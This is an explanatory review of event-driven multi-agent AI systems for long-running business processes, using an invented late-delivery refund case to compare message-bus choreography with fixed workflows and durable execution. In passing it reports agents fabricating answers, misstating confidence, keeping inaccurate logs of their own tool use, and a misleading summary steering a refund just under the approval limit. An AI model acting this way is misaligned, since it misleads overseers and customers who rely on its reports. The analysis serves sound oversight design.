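# Event-driven multi-agent systems for long-running business processes: coordination, failure isolation and human oversight

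## How agents run a business process through a message bus

An event-driven multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that coordinate by publishing short records of what has happened and reading each other's records, instead of calling one another directly. Companies are trying out this design on business processes that run for days or weeks, such as refunds, insurance claims and supplier payments. The records travel over a message bus, which is software that banks, retailers and logistics firms have long used to connect ordinary programs. Engineers understand fairly well how those programs fail, but they understand much less about what happens when the program receiving the records is a language model. They also disagree about how much of the process to leave to the model. Some would let agents react to events on their own, some would keep a fixed process that calls agents for single steps,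 and some would let one agent act while others only advise.

### Agents, events and the bus

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle. By this definition, a program that sends a model one prompt and saves the reply is not an agent, because it has no loop.

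Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) point out in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* that older, rule-based automation suits repetitive work where somebody can foresee every situation and write a rule for it. Their example is a bot that takes an invoice out of an email, extracts the data and enters it in another system. An agent can go beyond its rules, for instance when it assesses whether a loan application is fraudulent. Both kinds of software work on cases. A case is one run of a process, such as one customer's complaint from when it arrives until the company closes it.

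An event is a record that something happened. The example in the *Introduction* to Apache Kafka, an open-source message bus, has the key "Alice", the value "Made a payment of $200 to Bob" and a timestamp. Related events go into a topic, which works roughly like a folder of files. Any number of programs can write to a topic, and any number can subscribe to it to read each new event. The same bus can also carry commands, which instruct one program to do one thing, such as "send €60 to this account". An event such as "Refund approved" records a fact and leaves the response to the programs that read it. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* makes roughly the same distinction.

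Without a bus, one program typically calls another and waits for the reply. That works when the reply takes a fifth of a second, but it is awkward when the reply takes four days or the other program is down. A program that publishes an event waits, at most, for the bus to store it, which takes around ten milliseconds according to Apache Kafka. The publisher can then continue even if the subscribers are busy or switched off.

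### A complaint about a late delivery

In an invented example, a customer pays a shop €240 for a bicycle rack that arrives six days late, after the holiday it was for. On Monday 2 March, the customer fills in a complaint form and asks for a partial refund.

Five agents handle complaints at this shop. The intake agent reads the complaint and works out which order it concerns. The evidence agent collects the delivery records, and the decision agent proposes what to pay. The payment agent sends the money, and the notification agent writes to the customer. A human supervisor has to approve any refund above €50. The case takes two weeks and leaves nine events on the bus:

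| Day | Event | Publisher | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaint received | web form | intake agent |
| 1 | complaint registered | intake agent | evidence agent, which asks the carrier for its records |
| 5 | delivery record received | carrier's system | evidence agent |
| 5 | evidence collected | evidence agent | decision agent |
| 5 | refund of €60 proposed | decision agent | supervisor |
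| 11 | refund approved | supervisor | payment agent |
| 11 | refund sent | payment agent | the bank, outside the bus |
| 15 | refund settled | bank's system | notification agent |
| 15 | customer notified | notification agent | nobody; the case closes |

The fourth of these messages might look like this inside:

```
id:         0b7e-31
source:     evidence-agent
type:       evidence.collected
subject:    order 58213
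time:       2026-03-06 14:12
key:        case 4417
promised:   2026-02-20
delivered:  2026-02-26
summary:    Parcel sat at the carrier's depot for five days.
            Customer had paid for express delivery. Nothing
            suggests that the customer caused the delay.
```

The first four fields come from CloudEvents, a common format for event messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for CloudEvents Spans* require the identifier and source and recommend the type and subject. The case number is also a correlation identifier, a label used to collect the whole history of the case later. The summary is written in ordinary English. A conventional program would only store it, but the decision agent bases its proposal largely on it.

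### What the bus guarantees

Each subscriber saves its position in the event stream, which in Kafka is the number of the next event to read. After a crash, the replacement program starts from the last saved position. Suppose the payment agent reads "refund approved", sends the money and crashes before saving its new position. The replacement will read the event again and could pay the customer twice.

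If the agent saves its bookmark before sending the money and crashes in between, its replacement starts after the approval and the refund never goes out. This is at-most-once delivery, in which events can get lost but never repeat. If the agent sends the money first and crashes before saving the bookmark, the replacement reads the approval again and pays a second time. This is at-least-once delivery, in which events can repeat but never get lost. Under exactly-once delivery, each event takes effect one time, even if something crashes. This requires the program to save the bookmark and the result of its work together, so that either both are saved or neither is.

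Kafka can provide exactly-once delivery when the result is itself an event on another Kafka topic. A bank transfer happens in an outside system, and exactly-once delivery there generally requires that system's cooperation, according to Apache Kafka's documentation. Confluent, which sells a commercial version of Kafka, warns in *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* that some products advertised as exactly-once ignore failures in programs outside the messaging system.

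At-least-once delivery is Kafka's default and the usual choice, because a receiver can recognise and drop a repeated message, while a lost message gives it nothing to act on. The bank can recognise a repeated refund request if each request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the request is sent again.

Senders can also create duplicates. If the network fails just as the evidence agent publishes an event, the agent can't tell whether the event got through, so it sends it again. Kafka can number each sender's messages and discard the second copy. But if the agent crashes after publishing and starts its work over, it will write a new summary in different words and publish it as a new message. Kafka will keep both summaries because the numbering doesn't identify them as the same piece of work.

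Kafka also keeps events after subscribers have read them, for as long as the operator chooses. A subscriber can therefore move its bookmark back and read old events again, which engineers call replay. They typically use it after fixing a bug in a subscriber, to process the affected events again. Confluent's *A Distributed State of Mind* (2025) presents this stored log as the single source of truth from which a group of agents can recover after a failure. That seems accurate for the events but overstated for the agents, because a decision agent that uses a language model may propose €60 on the first reading and €40 on the second, even with the same evidence. One response is durable execution, which records the results of finished steps so that a restarted workflow can reuse them.

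Kafka guarantees the order of events only within a partition. It splits each topic into partitions and puts all of the topic's events with the same key into the same partition. If the key is the case number, every subscriber to a topic reads that topic's events for case 4417 in the order in which the bus stored them. Kafka doesn't guarantee order between cases, which rarely matters, or between topics, which can matter a good deal. For example, the shop might keep customers' messages in one topic and approvals in another. On day 11, the customer withdraws the complaint at 10:00 because the carrier has already paid, and the supervisor approves the refund at 10:05. The payment agent may well read the approval before the withdrawal. In its guidance on choreography, Microsoft warns that retries and extra copies of a service can also put events out of order, and advises engineers to design for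 late and duplicate arrivals.

### Two ways to decide what happens next

Two different designs, choreography and orchestration, can produce the same nine events. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (2019) defines choreography as participants collaborating by exchanging events, and orchestration as a central orchestrator invoking the participants.

Under choreography, each agent subscribes to the events that should trigger its work. For example, the evidence agent starts whenever "complaint registered" appears, the decision agent subscribes to "evidence collected", and the payment agent subscribes to "refund approved". No component holds the full list of steps, so the order in the table results from which agent subscribes to which event. If a decision needs two inputs, such as the carrier's record and a photograph from the customer, the decision agent has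 to track which have arrived. Similarly, in Microsoft's worked example of a drone delivery service, the delivery program waits for one message that the package is ready and another that a drone is available.

Under orchestration, a coordinator keeps the list of steps. It receives the complaint, instructs the intake agent to register it, waits for the result, instructs the evidence agent, and on day 5 marks the case as waiting for the supervisor. The agents need no information about one another, and an employee can check the status of case 4417 in one place. The coordinator may be an ordinary program or another agent.

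Suppose the shop wants a fraud check before any money leaves. With a coordinator, somebody adds a step to the list. With choreography, somebody can subscribe a new fraud agent to "refund approved" without changing anything else, but the payment agent subscribes to the same event and won't wait for the check. Somebody also has to change the payment agent to start on "fraud check passed" instead.

A message bus can support orchestration as well as choreography. Confluent describes an orchestrator that puts its instructions on a topic, from which a pool of worker agents takes them. If one worker fails, another picks up its share, and the orchestrator needs no special code to handle the loss. Dumas and colleagues arrange mixtures of the two approaches by complexity, from a fixed pipeline, through a supervising agent that routes each task to a specialist, to agents that choose their own tasks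 based on signals.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary subscriber

In Confluent's model, an agent receives events, processes them and emits new events, like any other subscriber. This describes the connections adequately, but the agent's processing is unlike what the bus normally has to handle.

A conventional subscriber often finishes with an event in milliseconds, but an agent may need minutes. In Kafka's share groups, a newer feature, several workers draw events from a common pool, and each locks the event it takes. By default the lock lasts 30 seconds, after which Kafka offers the event to another worker. An agent that spent four minutes on a complaint would lose its lock before finishing, and a second agent would start on the same complaint, possibly followed by a third. Operators can lengthen the lock, but they have to remember to do so.

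An agent also usually cannot read new messages while it works. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, note that language-model agents read, think and act in sequence, although in many uses new information arrives partway through. Their framework lets a model take in new input while it is still thinking, and they demonstrated it on video, computer games and monitoring. An agent that works in sequence would not read the customer's withdrawal until it had finished preparing the transfer.

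Agents' outputs also vary. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is repeated success, and reliability is what matters for a refund desk. They list several ways language models fall short on reliability: models fabricate answers, lose track of a task over long contexts, react to small changes in prompt wording, and often misstate their confidence.

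Because agents read free text, they can tolerate changes in message format, but they can also act on errors that no program detects. If a programmer renames the field "delivered" to "arrival date", an ordinary subscriber may break, and Microsoft lists such changes among the hazards of sharing events between services. An agent would probably still understand the message. But if the evidence agent wrongly writes "the parcel never arrived" in its summary, the claim is plausible, so the decision agent may well propose refunding all €240, and no program raises an error. Ordinary software will also accept a false date in the right format, but it can go wrong only through the fields it reads, while an agent can go wrong through any sentence in the message.

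### What two weeks do to a case

The computing in case 4417 might add up to ten minutes. The rest is waiting: four days for the carrier, six for a supervisor on leave and four for the bank. An agent does its part and stops, since it doesn't need to run during the waits. A later run continues the case from what the earlier one stored. That record matters even more because somebody will probably restart a server in the meantime.

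Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) study such systems in *Always-On Agents* and define them by what persists between runs. One of their examples is a customer-support agent that carries a case across many sessions and operators. They argue that stored material becomes less reliable over time in specific ways. A saved credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire. An old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. When an agent condenses a long history, it can drop a date or reference number that a later step needs.

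In the refund case, the problems could be mundane. The customer may close the bank account between day 1 and day 11. The shop may lower its approval limit on day 8, leaving it unclear which limit applies to a proposal from day 5. The approving supervisor may be a stand-in who never saw the original complaint.

The model can also change while a process is running. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of the builders of 86 deployed systems. It reports that prompts and tests come to depend on the behaviour of one model, and a newer model can then break a working system, so some teams keep old models running alongside new ones. If the shop upgrades on day 8, the model that explains the refund to the customer will not be the one that proposed it.

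### How common such systems are

Asynchronous agents are fairly common, but few agents mainly serve other software. In Pan and colleagues' data from April to November 2025, 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could run asynchronously, some in hourly or overnight batches, and 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Only about 8% of the surveyed systems mainly served other programs instead of people. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a predefined workflow.

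Agent use has since grown at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. Across all industries, the share did not exceed 12% in any single business function.

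Most of the numbers on agents working together come from vendors with products to sell. For its *State of Agentic Orchestration & Automation* (2026), Camunda, which makes workflow software, commissioned a survey of 1,150 managers and software architects at large organisations in autumn 2025. Of these, 71% reported using agents, but only 11% of agent projects had reached production in the past year. In the same survey, 48% reported that their agents worked in silos, and 10% were using "agentic orchestration", Camunda's term for agents inside a managed process. According to *Agentic Shift*, Databricks, a data-platform company, measured a 327% rise in multi-agent workflows in four months, though the starting number could have been very small.

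Good figures on agents that share a message bus are lacking. The closest evidence comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. As of mid-2026, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding tools, and they had not seen a company intentionally connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. When a customer's query passed through more than one agent, the first typically handed over the whole query, and often only one agent was active at a time. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of firms, so we can't derive a percentage from their findings, but the findings are consistent with what Pan and colleagues found a year earlier. A refund desk with five agents on a bus is probably still more advanced than what most companies run.

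## The case for agents that react to events

Many public advocates of choreography, in which agents react to events without a coordinator, work for companies that sell message buses. Falconer and Sellers work for Confluent, which sells an event-driven platform, and argue in their conference talk *The Future of AI is Event-Driven* that "rigid request/response models" limit agents. Manditereza, who works for the message broker company HiveMQ, makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Benefits of Event-Driven Architecture for AI Agent Communication*. They may still be right, but their commercial interest may explain why they say so little about the drawbacks.

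### The argument

Manditereza first compares the number of connections agents need with and without a broker. If 51 agents call one another directly, they need up to 1,275 connections, one for each pair. With a broker they need 51, and each additional agent adds one more. The 1,275 figure is a worst case, though. The refund desk's five agents could form ten pairs, but its process needs connections for only about four of them.

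The argument that events make a system easier to change is better. When a sales agent publishes that a large deal has closed, finance agents can revise their forecasts and supply agents can adjust stock, and nobody has to edit the sales agent to add another subscriber. The shop could add a sixth agent that subscribes to "evidence collected" and looks for carriers that are often late, and the other five would run as before. This works well for agents that only read events, but not for one that has to stop something, like the fraud check.

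Replacing an agent is also harder than Manditereza suggests. In the article's example, a company runs a new forecasting agent alongside the old one. Both read the same requests, and the new one publishes to the usual topic. The article describes the sales agents as unaffected, but they will receive two forecasts for every request while both versions publish. Similarly, two decision agents running side by side would propose two refunds for case 4417, unless somebody had planned for the duplication.

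For processes that last weeks, the strongest argument for agents that react to events is probably that a slow agent need not block the others. Manditereza describes an engineering agent that announces the start of a six-hour simulation, publishes progress reports as it works, and then publishes the result. Meanwhile, the agent that requested the simulation does other work.

The broker can also control which components can publish to or read each topic. The shop could configure it to accept "refund approved" events only from the supervisor's approval screen, so that the decision agent could not approve its own proposal.

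### Four patterns on a bus

Confluent rebuilds four common multi-agent designs on Kafka to show how much coordination code a company can avoid writing. Much of the reduction comes from consumer groups. A consumer group is a set of copies of one program that share a topic, with each of the topic's partitions assigned to one copy at a time.

In the orchestrator-worker pattern, a central agent assigns tasks to workers. Suppose its commands go to a topic with 12 partitions and the shop runs three copies of the evidence agent, so each copy reads four partitions. If complaints pile up after Christmas and the shop starts a fourth copy, Kafka reassigns the partitions and each copy reads three. If a copy crashes, the others take over its partitions and continue from the saved positions, which Kafka calls offsets. Because the case number is the key, one copy normally handles all the commands about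 case 4417. Without these features, the shop's programmers would have to write code to track which workers are running and which cases each one is handling.

Reassignment evens out the number of partitions each worker handles. Confluent adds that this gives the workers similar workloads, but the number of partitions is a poor measure of work when one difficult complaint takes an agent twenty times as long as a simple one. Later complaints in the same partition have to wait, so a slow agent can delay other customers, although it doesn't delay the sender or other kinds of agent.

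The hierarchical pattern repeats this arrangement in layers. A mid-level agent reads commands from the topic above it and publishes commands to the topic below. Agents at the same level under one parent form a consumer group, so operators can add or remove agents without changing the parent.

In the blackboard pattern, all the agents read and write one shared topic, and a key or field in each message shows which agent wrote it. Each agent needs its own consumer group, because agents in the same group would split the messages between them.

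In the market pattern, agents compete for tasks or resources. They publish bids to one topic and asks to another, and a small program matches them and publishes the deals to a third. Without the topics, each agent would have to exchange offers with every other agent.

The first two patterns still have an agent in charge. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) makes the same distinction between orchestrator-worker systems, in which a central manager plans and steers, and systems in which agents can divide the work among themselves using blackboards, votes or auctions. Crash recovery and load spreading are reasons to use a bus, but a company can have both while a coordinator decides every step. The case for choreography therefore has to rest on what a company gains by removing the coordinator.

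### Removing the coordinator

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, argue that a central controller is a single point of failure, and that its choices multiply as agents join. Their system, RAPS, has no controller. Each agent subscribes to messages with a plain-language description of its role, such as "Python Expert". A broker function compares every new message with these descriptions, by scoring their similarity or asking a language model, and passes the message to the agents that match. Agents revise their subscriptions as work proceeds, and each one keeps an estimate of how reliable its peers are.

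Li and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing methods on five benchmarks. Each run starts from a single query and ends when the agents signal that they have finished or reach a step limit, so these runs differ greatly from a case that lasts two weeks. A refund desk would probably prefer fixed topics for anything involving money, because with matching by meaning, whether an approval reached the payment agent would depend on a model's judgement.

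Evidence from SAP, the business-software company, is mixed. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) simulated 208 business scenarios with up to 200 available agents. A broker delivered events, and a central orchestrator chose which agents to call. They tested one orchestrator that planned the steps in advance and one that decided as it went. Both did worse with 200 agents than with fewer than ten, especially on simple tasks that needed one to three agents. Dhanyamraju and colleagues suggest that the larger, more confusing choice of agents may have contributed, which fits Li's complaint about central controllers.

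But they also tested a central component that merged related events into one task and let urgent tasks interrupt others. It cut the queueing time of urgent tasks by 14% to 75%. With 200 agents, it also raised the completeness of answers about related events by over 20 percentage points, although this measure did not penalise false additions. In the refund case, the customer's withdrawal and the supervisor's approval are related events. Under choreography, somebody has to assign one of the agents to bring them together.

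### BusMA

*BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a message bus for language-model agents and compares it with frameworks in which a central agent manages the conversation. The bus gives each agent an address and a first-in, first-out message queue, and stores all messages in a shared history. Worker agents search the web, analyse images or run code. A worker can either use one of its tools or send a named agent a message, which it labels as discussion, a challenge, guidance or a request for explanation. A Chair agent without tools contacts the first worker, reads the shared history whenever a worker writes to it, and submits the final answer.

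Peng and colleagues used 12 sets of questions on images, mathematics and knowledge, with 200 questions from each. They ran every framework on two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and also gave a single Gemini agent the same tools as BusMA's workers. The average scores were:

| System | Who directs the work | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| BusMA | Chair, but workers can write to one another | 68.6% | 76.3% |
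| OctoTools | planner | 63.8% | 73.8% |
| SmolAgents | manager | 61.1% | 70.1% |
| LangGraph | supervisor | 56.3% | 67.0% |
| AutoGen | router that picks the next speaker | 52.5% | 58.1% |
| One agent with the same tools | itself | not tested | 70.5% |

BusMA came first in 18 of the 24 combinations of question set and model. Some of its leads were tiny, such as half a percentage point on one set, or one question in 200. Its largest gains over the single agent came where agents could check intermediate steps, as in the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, where it scored 96.5% against 78%. The single agent did slightly better on two sets of visual puzzles. It also had a higher average than three of the four rival multi-agent frameworks, which suggests those three were fairly weak baselines.

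The thirteenth task was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. BusMA answered 48.5% correctly, compared with 44.2% for OpenDeepResearch and 38.2% for MagenticOne, two systems built for this kind of work. A single call to Gemini-2.5-Flash with tools scored 17.6%.

To find the source of the gains, Peng and colleagues replaced the Chair with a conventional manager and stopped the workers from writing to one another. Accuracy fell by 7 points on MathVista, 4.5 on PuzzleVQA and 1.5 on GPQA. This suggests that communication between peers helps, but the replacement also changed the coordinator's prompt, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. When they kept the Chair and the bus but used SmolAgents' workers, the system still beat SmolAgents by 4 to 10 points.

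In the showcase example that Peng and colleagues present as successful mutual correction, the agents wrongly decided that a correct formula had an exception. The problem asks for the probability that a triangle formed by three randomly chosen corners of a regular polygon with 2n+1 sides contains the polygon's centre. After several exchanges, the Chair and the code agent reached the correct formula, (n+1)/(4n−2). They kept challenging it, however, and decided that it fails for n=1, where they put the probability at 0. For n=1 the polygon is itself a triangle and contains its centre, so the probability is 1, as the formula gives.

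They do acknowledge another failure. The web agent wrongly stated that a molecule had the symmetry in question, and the Chair, which had no search tool, chose that answer because the web agent had presented it most confidently.

For a refund desk, the larger problem is that BusMA hardly tests events. Senders name their receivers, and a worker that has sent a message suspends itself until another message reactivates it. In the experiments, only one agent ran at a time, and the tasks typically involved two or three agents. The results are decent evidence for letting agents question one another directly, but the experiments don't test whether agents should react to published events, or how such a system copes with crashes and long waits.

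### From blackboards to AutoGen

The ideas behind this view are much older than language models. In the actor model, which dates from 1973, a program consists of separate actors that keep their data private and affect one another only through messages. Blackboard systems also date from the 1970s. *ARIADNE* (2026) describes their agents as interacting indirectly, through a shared workspace that collects hypotheses, constraints and partial results. Peng and colleagues trace their design partly to the "Information Bus" of 1993, a shared channel for independent programs.

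Researchers have since built blackboard systems with language models, and some kept a controller. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through the blackboard, but a control unit that uses a language model chooses which agent acts next. The design in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) is closer to choreography, because a main agent posts a request and each helper decides whether to respond. In one example, three of the eight helpers responded.

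The best-known move towards events among agent frameworks was Microsoft's redesign of AutoGen, which began as a toolkit for agents that chat with one another. Developers had found teams of these agents hard to debug and scale. Microsoft's *New AutoGen Architecture Preview* (2024) announced a new architecture based on the actor model, and the company released it as version 0.4 in January 2025 (*AutoGen reimagined*, 2025). In this version, agents exchange asynchronous messages, and developers can build either fixed or decentralised workflows.

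Later in 2025, Microsoft introduced Agent Framework to succeed AutoGen as its main framework, and VentureBeat reported that AutoGen would get fixes but no new features. Microsoft's migration guide calls AutoGen's event-driven layer "too complex for most users". Agent Framework sends typed messages along the edges of a graph that the developer defines, whereas AutoGen's graph feature broadcast messages to all agents. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 in April and advertised its graph engine for "deterministic, repeatable processes".

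This is only moderate evidence against the view. Microsoft complained that developers struggled to program with events, not that event-driven systems had failed in use. Its migration guide is also partly promotional. The guide says AutoGen's agent teams have no built-in way to save progress, although Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4* had advertised saving and restoring progress as a new feature.

LinkedIn, by contrast, coordinates its agents through its existing messaging system, which already provided ordered delivery, persistent retries and a searchable history, according to a summary by ZenML, a maker of AI infrastructure software. LinkedIn's example is more useful evidence than a vendor's because LinkedIn is using the messaging system, not selling it, but the choice of a messaging system doesn't show who decides the next step.

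### What supporters concede

Supporters mostly claim that event-driven agents are easier to trace. Microsoft argued in its preview that agents are easier to observe and debug when a central component delivers all the messages. That is true of the messages, but a stalled case is hard to diagnose because no agent needs to know the overall workflow, a property Manditereza counts as a benefit. An employee who wants to know why a case has stopped must work out which event should have come next. Microsoft's later guide lists a clear picture of the data flow among the benefits of its graph.

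In Manditereza's account, each agent builds its own view of the current state from the events it has read, so the agents' data may agree only after a delay. The article calls this "sufficient consistency for most use cases", which concedes that there may be exceptions, and refunds may be one of them. On day 11, the payment agent could send the €60 while a customer-service agent that has not yet read the latest events tells the customer that the refund still needs approval.

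Supporters are most explicit about message formats. Confluent wants agents to exchange standardised messages, for example in JSON, a common format with named fields. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) applies strict rules to agents in software development. They may submit only structured JSON, and an ordinary program checks each submission before adding it to a permanent log. In the larger of two trials, four agents completed 50 tasks this way. However, the checking program is a central orchestrator, so the system enforces its rules using the component that choreography is supposed to remove.

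Supporters need to show that choreography beats a coordinator on the same event bus. A fair test would run the same agents on the same thousand complaints under both designs, with crashes and late messages included. It would record wrong refunds, cases that stall unnoticed, and the time it takes to add a fraud check or replace an agent. Supporters also need to show that companies change their agents often enough for the flexibility to matter. That seems plausible with 200 agents from many departments. But a refund desk with five agents and a fixed approval rule may change its process only twice a year, and editing a central list of steps that often takes little work.

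## The case for a fixed process that calls agents

Many researchers in business process management, the study of how organisations design and run their processes, would fix the order of the refund desk's steps in advance and use agents only within those steps. Companies that make workflow engines, the software that runs these processes, tend to agree, though they have a product to sell, as do message bus vendors. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also built their agents this way.

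Engineers can draw the process as a diagram or write it as ordinary code. The standard notation for such diagrams is Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), in which boxes stand for tasks, arrows for their order, and diamonds, called gateways, for branches. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) turns these diagrams into running programs. The diagram determines when each task starts, and an agent works out how to do it. Where two tasks run in parallel, a gateway can hold the process until both have finished, so the decision agent would not have to track which of its inputs had arrived.

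As code, the refund process might look like this:

```
complaint = run_agent("intake", form)
request_record_from_carrier(complaint)
record    = wait_for("delivery record", case)
evidence  = run_agent("evidence", complaint, record)
proposal  = run_agent("decision", evidence)
if proposal > 50:
    answer = wait_for("supervisor's answer", case)
    if answer == "no": stop
send_refund(proposal, case)
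wait_for("refund settled", case)
run_agent("notification", case)
```

Agents do the reading and judging, and the first "if" line enforces the approval rule. A misleading sentence in the evidence summary can't make the code skip supervisor approval for a €60 refund, but it could lead the decision agent to propose €49, which the code would pay without approval.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) calls it a category error to let a model control loops, branches and the order of steps. A model samples every output from a probability distribution, including its choice of the next step. If it chose correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get nine steps in a row right about 91% of the time. The paper holds that better models can't remove this flaw. That seems too strong, because a model that erred once in a million steps would be good enough for a refund desk. But an "if" statement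 takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time for the same input, so there is little reason to use a model for simple comparisons, such as checking whether 60 is more than 50.

### How an engine resumes a case

Case 4417 lasts two weeks, and the code above would be of little use if a server restart sent it back to the first line with nothing saved. Durable execution solves this. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK*, published by the maker of a widely used engine, explains the method with a pizza order. The refund case would work the same way:

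1. The code reaches the decision agent's step. The worker, which is the program running the code, sends the engine's central service a command to run that step.
2. The agent proposes €60, and the service stores the result in the history of the case.
3. The worker crashes. After a time limit, 10 seconds by default, the service makes the work available to another worker.
4. The new worker runs the code again from the first line, with the original complaint form. It compares each command with the history. Where the history already contains a result, the worker uses it and doesn't run the step, so the decision step returns €60 without a call to the model.
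5. Once the worker passes the last stored result, it issues commands for real again.

Replaying events on a bus can change an agent's proposal, and storing the answer prevents this. The engine also keeps wrong answers, so if the agent mistakenly proposed €240, every replay returns €240.

The same mechanism handles waiting. AWS's *Determinism during replay* explains that its engine can shut the program down during a wait and later run it again from the top, using the stored results of finished steps. According to AWS, a case can pause this way for up to a year without charges for idle computing. The engine handles a six-day wait for a supervisor much as it would handle a six-day crash. The payment step still needs an idempotency key, because a crash just after the transfer leaves no result in the history.

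### Why the controlling code must be deterministic

Replay works only if the code issues the same commands in the same order every time. Temporal's walkthrough illustrates a failure with a report program that draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run the number is 84, so the program starts a timer. On replay it is 14, so the program skips the timer and requests the report. This doesn't match the timer recorded in the history, so the engine can't continue. By default it keeps retrying until somebody fixes the code.

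Few programmers would put a random number in a refund process, but they might well have the code look up the approval limit in the shop's settings. Suppose the shop raises the limit from €50 to €100 on day 8. When the supervisor answers on day 11, the code runs again from the top, finds that the €60 refund is below the limit, and goes straight to the payment. The history has a request to the supervisor at that point, so the case gets stuck. AWS warns about changing settings and recommends reading them inside a step, so that the engine stores the value. The €50 limit from day 5 would then apply until the case closes. The shop may not want that, but an employee can at least look up which limit applied.

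Calls to language models belong inside steps for the same reason. Temporal matches a step by its type and identifier, not by its input, so the shop can change a prompt or upgrade the model on day 8 without breaking running cases.

Changing the order of steps is harder, because some cases may have started two weeks earlier under the old order. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) says that a change to the part a case has not yet reached will replay, but a change to the part it has already run causes a failure unless programmers mark the version. Suppose the shop inserts a fraud check before the payment. A case that is still waiting for the supervisor will pick up the check. A case that is waiting for the bank will fail, because its history has a payment where the new code has a fraud check. Temporal recommends keeping workers with the old code running until the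 old cases finish.

### Whether an engine requires a fixed order

*LogAct* (2026) objects that durable workflows assume a control flow defined in advance, whereas an agent's next step depends on what the model infers at the time. Temporal (2025) calls this kind of objection a myth. In its example, the code is a loop that asks a model for the next action, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and asks again. The loop is deterministic, but nobody knows beforehand which actions it will run. After a crash, the engine returns the model's recorded choices and the agent continues from there. Temporal names OpenAI's Codex web agent and Replit's Agent 3 as products built this way.

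Temporal is right about replay. *LogAct* is stronger on undoing actions, because nobody can write an undo step in advance for an action that a model invents during a run. But Temporal's reply weakens the case for a fixed process. If an engine can recover an agent that chooses its own steps, crash recovery is no reason to fix their order. Similarly, a bus's crash recovery is no reason to remove the coordinator. Supporters of a fixed order have to show that it gives better results, lower costs or better records.

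### Four ways to control a lamp

*Agentic Orchestration and Orchestration of Agents* (Rinderle-Ma, Mangler and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. In the first, one agent runs everything without being given a process. The second is the same, except that the agent has the rules in its instructions. In the third, an explicit process calls agents that aren't given the rules, and in the fourth it calls agents that are.

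They built all four for a simulated room with a lamp. The rules set a target brightness for each part of the day and turn the lamp off when the room is empty. Each run squeezed 12 hours into 72 seconds, with a check every second. In the third and fourth designs, the process itself enforced some of the rules. A fifth version used no model at all. Rinderle-Ma and colleagues ran the designs ten times with the model Gemma 4 31B and measured:

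- precision, the share of the actions taken that the rules required;
- recall, the share of the required actions taken, counting only readings that the system had actually made;
- time-sensitive recall, which also counts changes that the system missed because the agent was still busy with an earlier reading;
- log error, the average difference between the number of sensor readings in the controller's log and the number that took place.

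| Design | Precision | Recall | Time-sensitive recall | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, general instructions | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 35 |
| Agent alone, with rules | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 106 |
| Process calling an agent, general instructions | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Process calling an agent, with rules | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Process without a model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

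With a process around the agent, the system took every required action for the readings it made. That advantage mostly disappears when missed readings are counted, because the model was too slow to check once per second. A refund desk has days to act, so ordinary recall, which leaves out missed readings, is the more relevant measure.

The version without a model scored perfectly because the rules it followed also defined the correct answers. The experiment left out requests from people in the room, although Rinderle-Ma and colleagues name these as the main reason to use an agent there. They tried only one set of prompts, and results varied widely between runs. They call several of these weaknesses glaring, so the numbers are better read as a demonstration of the measures than as a ranking of designs.

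The result on logs is more convincing. Both agents that worked alone were told to log every tool they used. The agent with the rules was off by an average of 106 readings per run, although its instructions called for only about 72. Rinderle-Ma and colleagues conclude that the surrounding software should always keep the log. They also found timing rules hard to enforce from inside an agent, because nobody can predict how long a model will reason. If the shop wants to remind the supervisor after three days, the engine should run the timer.

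Their second scenario, registering blood donors under European rules, is closer to a business process. Donors must be able to withdraw consent at any point, and in certain cases a physician decides whether they are eligible. Rinderle-Ma and colleagues consider a single agent with tools unacceptable here, even if it can consult the official guide. In their design, agents handle tasks such as answering donors' questions, while a withdrawal service runs alongside the whole process and can stop it at any time. The refund desk could treat a customer's withdrawal the same way.

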